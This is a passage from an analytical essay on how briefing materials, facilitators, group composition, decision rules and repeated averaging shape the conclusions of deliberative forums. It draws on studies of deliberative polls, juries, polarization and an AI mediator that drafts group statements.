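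AI mediators go further and write the group's conclusion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes one such system. Participants wrote down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafted several possible group statements. The system predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings, and presented the winner. Participants then criticized this statement, and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

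A group that converges this way might have ended up somewhere else with a different mediator. Suppose four residents disagree about a tram, but all would accept it if fares covered the running costs, and all would also accept it if the city kept its buses. A mediator that drafts a statement with only one of these conditions will get unanimous approval, whichever it picks, and the residents could sincerely call either statement fair. To measure the mediator's influence, researchers would have to give the same opinions to several mediators, or to one mediator with different instructions, and compare where the groups end up.

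### What the briefing leaves out

Organizers of deliberative polls try to keep the briefing materials balanced by having experts with different views check them. EuroPolis took unusual care over this. According to Anicker, independent experts coordinated by the European Policy Centre, a think tank, wrote the first draft. Other experts and politicians from every political group in the European Parliament then commented on it over three rounds of revision, and a scientific advisory board approved the final version.

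Anicker nonetheless found the section on immigration one-sided. It listed arguments for and against several policies, and by his count 32 of the 33 arguments concerned costs, economic benefits or labor market needs. The list referred to migrants mostly as workers. The briefing described the debate over cultural integration as beyond its scope. It also presented quotas as caps on immigration, and points systems as a way to attract people with needed skills.

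The list also gave the risk of draining poor countries of skilled people as an argument against unregulated immigration, but not against policies that specifically select skilled migrants, where it applies at least as well.

The revision process balanced arguments for and against each policy, but not the kinds of consideration people might use to judge the policies. In the transport example, the winning project depended on whether discussion centered on cost or exhaust fumes. A briefing about immigration that deals almost entirely with economics could have a similar effect, even if every policy gets equal space.

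The range of policies can also be too narrow. Anicker quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who observes that deliberative polls leave out radical options of the left and the right. She calls such options impractical when governments, mainstream media or mainstream foundations pay for the event. Experts who write the briefing may also speak at the event, as some did at EuroPolis, so their choice of emphasis can influence participants twice.

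This is only one researcher's reading of one document, and it doesn't show that the document changed anyone's opinion. A proper test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, perhaps one focused on economics and another on rights and culture, and compare their final answers.

### Whether discussion corrects a slanted frame

Framing can work through wording alone. A program that leaves 95 percent of people in work also leaves 5 percent unemployed, but the first description may sound better. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman tested whether such wording still affects people who also encounter the opposite frame. The effects shrank and often disappeared when people received both frames, or when they discussed the problem with others who had received the opposite one. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone had started from the same frame.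 Spada and Vreeland cite his work among experiments in which framing influenced people less when they had to give reasons for their choices.

The EuroPolis small groups were more like the groups in which everyone had received the same frame. Their members held different opinions but had all received the same briefing. Anyone could have brought up religion or human rights, which the briefing left out, but it is easier to restate an unemployment rate as an employment rate than to notice a missing subject. Discussion can correct an omission only if someone notices the missing subject and the facilitator doesn't treat it as a distraction.

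The choice of materials matters more if people change their minds before discussion begins. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they took in information than during the formal discussion. Researchers later also tracked opinion by phase in Scottish juries on wind farms. In New Haven, most of the change in opinion about the airport seems to have come before the weekend.

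If this pattern is common, whoever selects the documents and witnesses may influence the endpoint more than the facilitator does. But Goodin and Niemeyer's evidence comes from a single small jury, and the information and discussion phases are hard to separate completely. Jurors talk to one another between presentations, and people who expect to explain their views later may read more carefully. Some of the change during the information phase may therefore come from expecting the discussion.

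### Whether deliberation leans one way

If organizers with similar views choose the materials and train the facilitators, their influence should move opinions in the same direction across many events. Critics have long suspected such influence. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accused advocates of deliberation of caring more about changing political outcomes than about democracy. From the left, the economist Dean Baker dismissed a 2010 series of American forums on the federal budget as propaganda, pointing out that they had a prominent conservative funder.

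*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for such a direction in deliberative polls from the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. The researchers collected 65 survey statements on which participants' opinions had changed significantly. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated each statement on five values, including cosmopolitanism, the tendency to see issues across national borders. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the change in support for each statement, measured in percentage points. A positive correlation means that support tended to rise more for statements that expressed the value more strongly.

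| Value | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberalism, as opposed to conservatism | .02 |
| Cosmopolitanism | .21 |
| Sustainability | −.13 |
| Egalitarianism | .17 |
| Collectivism, as opposed to individualism | .11 |

The polls showed no general movement to the left or right, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The clearest result was a shift toward cosmopolitan statements, but the correlation of .21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. That correlation is statistically significant at the usual threshold in a one-sided test but would not be in a two-sided test. The evidence on collectivism is weaker than Gastil and colleagues report. They give a probability of .09 that chance alone would produce a correlation that large, but with 65 statements the probability should be about .19.

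The correlations were stronger among the 25 statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs, reaching .43 for cosmopolitanism and .53 for collectivism. But Gastil and colleagues chose this breakdown only after seeing their first results. They also had no data on statements for which opinion did not change significantly, so the study can't show how often deliberation changes opinions in any direction.

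If the tendency is real, it could mean that informed reflection naturally moves people in one direction. People who listen to a wider range of people than they meet in daily life may come to see issues more broadly and learn that some of their beliefs about the world were wrong. On this view, cosmopolitan conclusions are closer to participants' full-consideration attitudes. The stronger shift on factual statements fits this explanation, since facts are what people are most likely to learn at such an event.

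The same result is also consistent with a bias shared by organizers. Participants get many of their facts from the briefing materials and panels, so a one-sided selection of facts would also show up most clearly in factual beliefs. This selection could be unintentional, since the experts who worked on the EuroPolis briefing may have found its economic emphasis natural because they usually discuss immigration in those terms.

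Gastil and colleagues also suggest that deliberation may bring egalitarian and collectivist ideas to mind, because it asks people to treat one another as equals and look for the common good. Those ideas may then influence people's answers to the final questionnaire, even if the discussion gave no better reasons for holding them. In that case the format itself favors those ideas, whoever runs it. If the effect came only from having them fresh in mind, it should fade in the weeks after the event.

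Opinions have continued to move in a shared direction at later events. In a 2021 American deliberative poll on climate and energy, opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more favorable to new nuclear power plants, which we would not expect from a simple progressive bias. In the Finnish comparison of human and automated facilitators, Lindell and colleagues predicted that opinions would become more progressive on average. Past results may justify that prediction, but they don't show whether the reasons or the format produced the shift.

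Deliberative polls follow roughly the same design everywhere, so their results could agree because the reasons favor one conclusion or because the design steers participants toward it. More polls of the same kind would not show which. A better test would have organizations with opposing views each write a briefing, choose witnesses and train facilitators, and would randomly assign each participant to one organization's event. If participants became more cosmopolitan at both a nationalist think tank's event and a cosmopolitan one's, organizer bias would be an unlikely explanation. If each organization moved people toward its own position, participants' final views would depend on who had organized the event.

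## How a group's starting views shape its conclusion

Groups that read the same briefing and work with equally neutral facilitators can still reach different conclusions, because their members arrived with different views. Choosing members at random limits these differences between groups but doesn't remove them. If 60 percent of a town wants a new tram, almost a third of randomly chosen five-person groups will start with a majority against it. Whether those groups finish against it depends on how they turn a split into a decision.

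### From a first split to a decision

In *Group decision and social interaction* (1973), the psychologist James Davis, who later ran the straw-poll experiments on mock juries, proposed a general way to describe this step. His theory connects members' preferences before discussion to the group's decision through a rule called a social decision scheme. For every way a group might split at the start, the rule gives the probability that the group will choose each option.

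Suppose there are two options, and a share p of the population favors one of them. If organizers pick groups of r people at random, the probability that exactly k members of a group favor that option is

C(r, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ʳ⁻ᵏ,

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of r. Let dₖ be the chance that a group with k supporters chooses the option. Multiplying each probability by its dₖ and adding up the results gives the share of groups that choose it. The table does this for the tram, with p = 0.6 and r = 5, under three possible schemes.

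| Supporters at the start | Share of groups | Majority wins | Two supporters are enough | One supporter is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | tram | tram | tram |
| 4 | 25.9% | tram | tram | tram |
| 3 | 34.6% | tram | tram | tram |
| 2 | 23.0% | no tram | tram | tram |
| 1 | 7.7% | no tram | no tram | tram |
| 0 | 1.0% | no tram | no tram | no tram |
| Groups that choose the tram | | 68% | 91% | 99% |

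Under the majority scheme, groups choose the tram more often than individuals do, even if nobody in the minority changes their mind. The effect grows with group size. The tram would win in 75 percent of groups of 11 and 98 percent of groups of 99. Two large assemblies from the same town are therefore much less likely to disagree than two small juries, as long as every group follows its initial majority and the town isn't evenly divided.

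In the table, the initial split fully determines the decision, but real groups are less regular. If groups that start at three to two follow their majority only three times in four, something other than the head count decides the remaining cases. It could be the speaking order, the facilitator, chance, or a difference in starting views that a head count misses, such as how strongly each member feels. Path dependence can therefore affect the decision only where a scheme's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and it matters most where they are close to one half.

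Davis's theory also helps answer whether groups correct their members' biases. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found no clear pattern in experiments comparing groups with individuals. They used decision schemes to work out why, and concluded that whether a group corrects bias depends most on how it reaches its judgment.

Suppose jurors learn something they should ignore about a defendant, and the share who would convict rises from 50 to 60 percent. In five-person groups that follow the majority, convictions rise from 50 to 68 percent, so the group nearly doubles the bias. If a single vote for acquittal is enough to acquit, convictions rise from 3 to 8 percent, so the group halves the bias.

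### When one correct member is enough

Which scheme a group follows depends largely on the kind of question. Suppose four of five people believe that 91 is prime. The fifth can settle the dispute by showing that 7 times 13 is 91. If the five were choosing the better of two paintings, a lone dissenter would have no comparable proof to show the others.

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out this distinction in 1986. They held that a correct answer is demonstrable when four conditions are met. Members must share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must understand the system well enough to recognize the right answer, and those who are right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. One correct member was usually enough for a group to solve mathematical problems that met these conditions,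 whereas the initial majority tends to win on questions without a demonstrable answer.

Many problems fall between these extremes. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, had groups of four try to infer a hidden rule from examples, and compared each group with four people working alone. The groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, which is what we would expect if a correct idea needed two supporters. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules, as if one person who saw the error could convince the rest. Groups may therefore be better at discarding bad answers than at recognizing good ones.

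It is less certain that correct members win by demonstrating their answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers had directly observed what group members say to each other. A confident member with a good reputation might persuade the group without explaining anything. When that member was right, the data would look the same as if he or she had demonstrated the answer, but the group would follow just as readily when he or she was wrong.

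### Where moral questions fall

Moral disputes usually don't meet the condition that members share a system of reasoning. Suppose a group must choose between a cheap hospital site and a more expensive one that poorer residents can reach by bus. Its members can demonstrate what each site costs and how long the journeys take, but not how much extra cost a shorter journey for poorer patients would justify. Even if there is a right answer and one member has it, she can't prove it to the others.

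Logic alone can't always settle which of its conflicting views a group should give up. In List's example of the government budget, anyone can prove that three spending increases and no tax rise are inconsistent, but the proof doesn't show which of the four positions to drop.

A lone dissenter can still win some moral arguments. If she points out that the cheap site has no step-free entrance, and everyone already cares about access for disabled patients, she may change the decision by herself. Her argument works like a demonstration because it joins a checkable fact to a value the others share. The more a moral question depends on such overlooked facts, the less the initial majority should matter. Where members disagree about values, we should expect the initial majority to prevail, so the conclusion will depend on who was invited. These predictions are extrapolated from the work of Laughlin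 and his colleagues, who tested mathematics and rule-finding, not ethics.

### First ballots and verdicts

Juries answer both factual and evaluative questions, and their members often disagree at the start. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 twelve-person criminal juries from interviews with jurors.

| Votes for guilty on first ballot | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
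|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 to 11 | 105 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 41 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 0 | 26 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The initial majority almost always won, even though these juries had to agree unanimously to convict or acquit. Any dissenter could have blocked a verdict, but most eventually joined the majority.

The minority in these juries may have been persuaded by the evidence rather than pressured by the majority. Evidence strong enough to convince nine jurors by the first ballot might well convince the other three after an hour of discussion. The first ballot is also an imperfect record of starting views, because some juries talk before they vote, and jurors who vote aloud may copy those who voted before them. Still, juries seldom reversed the result of the first ballot. If speaking order or the foreman's manner changed many verdicts,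 it probably did so before that ballot or in the few juries that were evenly split.

### Group polarization

After discussion, a group's average view often moves further toward the side it already favored. Psychologists call this group polarization. Sunstein's *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) brought this research to the attention of lawyers and political theorists. He predicted, for example, that people who tentatively favor gun control will favor it enthusiastically after discussing it with one another.

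Polarization can appear in the group's decision or in its members' private opinions. The decision can become more extreme without any member changing their mind, as can happen under the majority scheme. Private opinions measured after the discussion are better evidence that people changed their minds, although researchers often treat group decisions and private opinions as the same thing.

Sunstein gives two main reasons why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. The first is that people want to be well regarded by others and by themselves, so they adjust their position to fit the group's. The second is that members of a like-minded group know mostly arguments for their own side. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against it, and each of six supporters knows three of the arguments for it and one against, picked at random. After sharing them all, the group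 will know on average almost nine arguments for the policy and fewer than five against. Their side's lead has grown from two arguments to about four, although the full list is balanced. If three of the six had been opponents, with the opposite mix of arguments, the group would have heard about seven or eight on each side.

The two causes call for different remedies. If a group shifted because it heard a one-sided set of arguments, a witness who supplied the missing ones should undo the shift. The witness would do little for members who were seeking approval, and a sealed questionnaire would help them more.

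Some of the evidence for polarization comes from mock juries. Sunstein cites a 1976 jury simulation that found polarization and a review that found it in every other mock-jury study with enough published data to check. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Discussion polarized jurors' ratings of how severely a defendant deserved punishment, raising high ratings and lowering low ones.

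Dollar awards, by contrast, were systematically higher than the jury's median member had wanted beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made the awards more erratic, whereas simply averaging the figures of each jury's members would have produced awards that varied less than those of individuals. Starting views and discussion together can therefore lead similar groups to diverge, even when they all lean in the same direction.

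Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested polarization on political questions. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group included people from only one city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. Views within each group became more alike, and the difference between participants from the two cities grew.

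The result is striking because it appeared on every issue, but the experiment had only 63 people, or about ten groups of six. It also didn't mix residents of the two cities, so it can't show how the same people's views would have changed in more varied groups.

### Groups that did not polarize

Deliberative polls, which put people in mixed groups, give different results. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, combined 21 polls from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia, Bulgaria and China, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every policy issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases.

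They measured polarization as

P = (A₂ − A₁) × S,

where A₁ and A₂ are the group's average attitudes before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of .5 and −1 if it started below. P is therefore positive when a group moves toward the extreme it was already closer to. They also measured how much the spread of opinion within each group shrank.

Groups polarized in 45.4 percent of cases, and P averaged −.022, a slight movement toward the side opposite the one the group started on. A group of twenty would move slightly more than that if five members each shifted a tenth of the scale in the same direction and the rest didn't move. Members' views became more alike in 59.5 percent of cases, but the standard deviation within groups fell by only .013 on average.

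Luskin and colleagues take these small figures as a sign that participants weighed the merits of the arguments. If people had mostly sought approval, groups should have polarized and become more alike regularly and strongly. The researchers expect honest weighing to move opinions in no fixed direction, because it should correct whatever distortions participants brought with them. Everyday life makes some opinions too extreme and, through inattention, leaves others too close to the middle.

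Part of the −.022 movement may come from measurement error. Suppose a group's true average is .5, but careless answers put it at .55 on the first questionnaire. The second average will probably be closer to .5, and the index will show moderation even though nobody has changed their mind. Such errors make groups near the middle look less polarized than they are.

A comparison group helps to separate such effects from those of discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) includes one for two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries and asked about rules for virtual worlds. Among the 6,342 people who deliberated, disagreement fell on 61 percent of 71 questions and rose on 39 percent. Among 6,101 people who only answered the questionnaires twice, it fell on 97 percent, and the variance of their answers typically fell by 6 to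 7 percent.

This casts doubt on how much of the convergence in the 21 polls came from discussion. Luskin and colleagues give the example of a group that starts with a standard deviation of .245. A fall of .013 would reduce the variance by about 10 percent. If simply answering twice had the same effect in their polls as in Meta's, it would explain more than half of that reduction.

Goyal and colleagues also checked, for every pair of participants, whether the person who was more favorable to a proposal before deliberation was still more favorable afterward. I estimate from their correlation that about 62 percent of pairs kept their order on the typical question in 2022, compared with 65 percent in the comparison group. Deliberation reshuffled opinions in a way that a measure of average or spread would miss, but most of the reshuffling also happened in the comparison group.

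People in politically mixed groups also persuaded each other across the political divide at the American budget forums of 2010, where nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities sat at randomly assigned tables of about ten. Esterling and his colleagues found that participants changed both their general left–right position and their views on particular policies. Those who thought their table's discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. These findings don't fit the simple account that groups always push members further in the direction they already leaned.

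A group can avoid polarization even when its members start with similar views. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) found that people hostile to immigration became more tolerant even when they deliberated with others who shared their hostility. Luskin and colleagues list this study with results broadly like their own, but Goyal and colleagues list it among studies in which deliberation made polarization worse. Goyal and colleagues also describe a review of eighty papers that found increases and decreases in polarization about equally often.

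Experiments with real money rely less on what people say about themselves. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had participants divide money between themselves and others over three rounds. Some groups were like-minded and others mixed, and they decided either unanimously or by taking the median proposal. *Deliberation and Polarization*, apparently a later account of the same experiment, reports 216 participants and identifies the recipient as a local refugee organization.

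Discussion made decisions more moderate in every condition. Even groups of only selfish members kept less than selfish people deciding alone. Selfish members of mixed groups changed most, while generous members kept slightly more than before. These changes disappeared when everyone returned to deciding alone.

The experiment shows why a group's initial leaning need not determine which way it moves. People find it awkward to argue aloud for keeping money from refugees, even when everyone in the group wants to keep it. Fairness was therefore easier to argue for, much as higher awards were in the mock juries. A group can then move away from its members' shared preference even if no member's preference has changed, and its decision would be a poor guide to what they value in private.

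### Which design features matter

Luskin and colleagues credit three features of deliberative polls: participants don't have to compromise to reach a joint decision, organizers discourage them from announcing which policy they favor, and random selection and assignment usually put people with opposing views in each group.

Briefing materials probably also help. Sunstein accepted in 2000 that these polls don't systematically polarize, and he attributed this to materials that set out competing claims on each issue. That fits his account of one-sided argument lists, because a balanced briefing gives even a like-minded group some arguments that none of its members would have raised. Facilitators and discussion rules can also restrain a like-minded group, as they did in the Finnish experiment on the Swedish language.

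Nobody has properly separated these influences. A deliberative poll combines nearly all of them, so comparing it with an ordinary conversation can't show which ones matter. The allocation experiment suggests that a joint decision isn't enough to cause polarization, since its groups decided together, some by unanimous vote. But its participants faced a strong norm of fairness, which a debate on tax policy may lack. Both that experiment and the Finnish study of immigration suggest that like-minded membership isn't enough either. Polarization seems most likely when several conditions coincide, such as similar members, no outside information and no strong opposing norm.

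Citizens' assemblies do have to settle on joint recommendations, so we can't simply assume that the results from 21 polls hold for them.

### Less extreme but still apart

A group's starting views may determine which side it ends up on, even if the group doesn't polarize. Suppose one group begins at .3 and another at .7, and each moves .022 toward the middle, the average movement in the 21 polls. They finish at .322 and .678, so the first still opposes the policy and the second still supports it.

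It helps to write a group's final average as

A₂ = a + b × A₁.

If b is greater than 1, groups that started apart finish further apart. If b is between 0 and 1, they finish closer together. The starting average makes no difference only if b is 0. The dispute over polarization is mostly about whether b is greater than 1. The closer b is to 0, the more deliberation frees a group from its starting views.

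In the Finnish discussions about Swedish, a rough estimate of b for the like-minded critics and supporters is about 0.94 with rules and an active facilitator, and about 1.10 without them. So even the groups that didn't polarize ended almost as far apart as they had started. Most studies of deliberative polls can't be used to estimate b for strongly opposed groups, because random assignment gives every group a similar mix of opinions.

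Groups can also move far in opposite directions and still produce a small average shift. Across the 21 polls, Luskin and colleagues found an average P of −.022, but group averages moved by .092 when direction was ignored. Some of that movement was probably common to all the groups in a poll, because they had read the same briefing and heard the same experts, and the rest would be specific to individual groups.

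There is some evidence that groups with the same average starting view can reach different conclusions depending on what their members say. Goyal and colleagues examined a 2021 poll in which 617 participants from American colleges discussed political, economic and climate reforms in 116 online rooms. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposed to a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Among rooms with the same initial average, those where speakers voiced one point more support had a final average 1.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 1.2 points even among participants who had said nothing about the proposal. The association was stronger where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but not where they introduced more new ideas.

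The study can't establish that the statements caused the shifts. Someone who had already changed her mind after reading the briefing would speak in favor of her new view and report it afterward. This is less likely to explain the shift among participants who stayed silent, unless the whole group had interpreted the briefing in the same way. The ratings are also imprecise, since four human raters all agreed on only 37.5 percent of a sample of statements. This imprecision would usually make the association look weaker than it is.

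### Gender balance and the decision rule

Counting how many members start with each view assumes that all members have equal influence, which may not be true. Sunstein notes that mixed groups tend to give the least weight to the views of members with low social status. He sees this as a reason to let such people also meet separately, despite the danger of polarization, because otherwise their views may never develop or reach anyone else.

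Luskin and colleagues checked whether groups moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members. The groups did so slightly less than half the time on each measure (44.7 to 48.5 percent). Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, with the advantaged moving a little further. These averages don't rule out unequal influence in particular groups, but they provide no evidence that deliberative polls generally favor the views of advantaged members.

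Groups that have to decide together may behave differently. For *The Silent Sex* (2014), Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg had groups of five decide how to distribute income, including whether to guarantee a minimum for the poorest. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke less than their share and had less influence. When women were in the majority, they spoke more and raised the needs of children and the poor more often, and their groups chose more generous minimums. Requiring unanimity gave outnumbered women more of a say, which partly offset their disadvantage.

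Women in the experiment tended to want more support for the poor, so adding women also changed the group's starting views. If each group had adopted its middle member's preferred floor, groups with more women would have chosen a higher floor even without discussion. Starting views can't be the whole explanation, because men also talked more about the needs of the poor when their group had more women. The number of women seems to have changed what members felt able to say, as well as how they voted.

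The decision rule therefore affects how much a group's composition matters. An assembly with only a few members of some minority may hear less from them under simple majority rule than under a rule that requires their consent. But the first-ballot figures suggest that a veto doesn't protect a minority for long if the majority can keep arguing until the minority gives in.

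## Whether longer deliberation removes the dependence

A jury majority that can keep arguing until the last dissenter gives in will usually get agreement. If the other side had started with the majority, the same persistence would have produced the opposite verdict. The claim that enough time removes path dependence can therefore mean either that views eventually stop changing or that they would stop at the same place whatever course the discussion took. The first can be true without the second, and then the group's question has no unique answer.

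### Agreement by repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of how a committee might reach agreement on an unknown quantity by pooling its members' opinions. Each member assigns a weight to every member, including herself, and her weights add up to 1. In each round, she replaces her opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions from the round before. All the members update at once, so nobody gains by going first, unlike in the models of speaking order.

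Suppose two residents disagree about how much their town should spend on a park, in thousands of dollars. The first starts at 0 and gives the other's opinion a weight of 0.5. The second starts at 90 and gives the first's opinion a weight of 0.25. The last two columns show what happens if they swap weights.

| Round | First resident | Second resident | First, weights exchanged | Second, weights exchanged |
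|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 45 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 28.1 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 59.1 | 60.5 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Eventually | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The disagreement shrinks by three-quarters in every round, so after three rounds it has almost gone in both versions. But the residents agree on 60 in one version and 30 in the other. If they start at x₁ and x₂, and give each other's opinions weights of a and b respectively, they end at

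(b × x₁ + a × x₂) / (a + b).

This expression keeps its initial value in every round, so more rounds bring the two closer together without changing where they will meet. Later work on the model has also focused on whether people converge, which *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* treats as the main issue.

Strangers at an assembly have to judge each other's expertise in the first few hours, perhaps from who sounded confident or whose point the facilitator picked up. The course of the discussion then sets the weights they give each other's views, so the same two people could have ended at either 60 or 30. If the weights instead express a settled judgment of the other person's expertise, residents bring them to the discussion along with their starting views, and 60 and 30 are the answers of two different pairs.

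More time does help if something outside the group keeps moving everyone toward the same answer. Suppose each round also brings fresh evidence that the right figure is 40, and both residents move a tenth of the way toward 40 after averaging. Both versions now approach 40, and the difference of 30 between them falls to about 10 after ten rounds and about 1 after thirty. This works only if the residents see the same evidence in every version of the discussion and keep responding to it. Construction costs and journey times can supply such evidence, but it is much less clear what would do so for the value of a rainforest.

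### Aumann's agreement theorem

DeGroot's model assumes that members average their opinions using weights. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, derived agreement between rational people without assuming any weights. He proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Priors are the probabilities they start with, and posteriors are the ones they hold after receiving their own information. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

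The result is surprising because the two may have quite different information. Suppose one councillor had read only the passenger survey for the bus line and the other only the cost report. The first would announce 75 percent and the second 33 percent. If each knows how the other reasons, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with her own. Both then arrive at 60 percent, as the councillor who read both documents did.

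The theorem also needs assumptions that its statement leaves out. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each updates it by conditioning, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman argues that weakening any one of these assumptions in a natural way lets people with the same prior agree to disagree.

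The theorem does not cover disagreements about values, because it concerns the probability of an event. Two residents may both put a new tram's chance of paying for itself at 60 percent and still disagree about whether to build it, because one cares more about the street trees it would replace. Someone who thinks that moral claims are true or false could reply that "we ought to build the tram" also has a probability. But then the assumption of a common prior fails. People who grew up with different moral outlooks give such claims different probabilities before they hear any argument, so the theorem does not require them to converge.

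Even when all its assumptions hold, Aumann's result guarantees agreement only within a single conversation, and two conversations between the same people can end in different agreements. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and want to know whether the coins match. Each thinks the probability is 50 percent, and neither learns anything when they tell each other so. They now agree, and talking for longer won't change their estimates unless one of them reveals how a coin landed. If Ann had instead started by saying "mine is heads", Ben would have known at once whether the coins matched. The priors and private information are the same in both conversations, so the endpoint depends on what Ann chose to mention.

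### Agreeing on what matters

Some theorists of deliberation have given up on agreement about the decision itself. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, argue that good deliberation should instead produce "meta-consensus", or agreement about the nature of the issue. Under meta-consensus, participants accept one another's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently, and accept disputed beliefs as credible and relevant. They also agree on which options are worth considering or on how the options relate to one another, as when their preferences are single-peaked.

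Niemeyer and Dryzek's example is the Queensland jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rainforest road. Over four days in 2000, the jury's 12 members weighed five options, from paving the road to closing it and restoring the land. Niemeyer and Dryzek describe four positions on the road.

| Position | Priority | Does the road help the community? | Does it harm the environment? | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
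| Pragmatist | community | no | no | leave it as it is |
| Preservationist | environment | no | yes | close it |
| Optimist | community | yes | no | upgrade it |
| Propitiatist | environment | yes | yes | upgrade it |

Propitiatists think upgrading the road would reduce the runoff that worries them. They share the Preservationists' priority but want the opposite outcome, which the Optimists also want for a different reason. People in all four positions accepted that both the community and the environment mattered. By the end, the jurors also agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and all the other options.

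Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* that agreement of this kind can coexist with continuing disagreement about values, beliefs and preferences. If they are right, a group may have nothing left to learn about an issue and still be divided on it. Its decision then depends on how many members hold each position and how they vote.

They also warn that we should look closely at what a meta-consensus contains and how it came about. Path dependence supports this warning because a group can settle on one set of relevant considerations when it might have settled on another, such as cost instead of exhaust fumes in the transport example. Reducing five options to "close it or keep it" also changes the agenda, and a similar change altered the winner in the flying club.

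### The Deliberative Reason Index

Researchers can measure part of this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) developed in *How Deliberation Happens*. The index measures how far people's agreement on considerations matches their agreement on what to do. Before and after a forum, each participant privately sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranks a short list of policies. One statement for the Queensland jury was that nobody should develop World Heritage areas.

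The researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of participants (66 pairs in a group of 12). One measures how similarly the pair sorted the statements, and the other how similarly they ranked the policies. A pair with correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 is inconsistent, because they see the issue in much the same way but prefer different policies. A pair with −0.4 on both is perfectly consistent, because they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the issue. The index combines these comparisons into a group score, which is about 0 for random answers and between 0 and 1 for most real groups.

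The index rose in 16 of 19 forums, and 11 of those rises were statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. The largest rise was in the Queensland jury, from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think that public campaigning over the road had divided people who already agreed on much, and that the jury undid this division. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, while it fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in a comparison group that only answered the questionnaires.

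Pressure to conform probably doesn't explain most of these gains. It would tend to bring people's policy rankings together without changing how they see the issue, and that lowers the index. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a group could score higher by unthinkingly adopting an expert's whole way of seeing the issue, but they found no sign that this drove their results.

A high score is still compatible with any decision. Two juries could both score 0.6, with one closing the road and the other paving it, if each jury's preferences fit its own understanding of the issue. The index can show that a group has become more coherent, but we would have to compare the juries' decisions to learn whether different paths of deliberation lead to the same one.

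Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to do better but found no such effect. They estimate that each extra day lowers the index by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.064, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.06 per day. A rise of 0.06 would be half the average gain from deliberating at all. The test was also weak because all the forums lasted between one and four days, and 17 of the 19 lasted three or more, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of deliberating over ten weekends. Group building at the outset made the clearest difference, especially having participants work out their own rules for the discussion.

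### Settling during a long process

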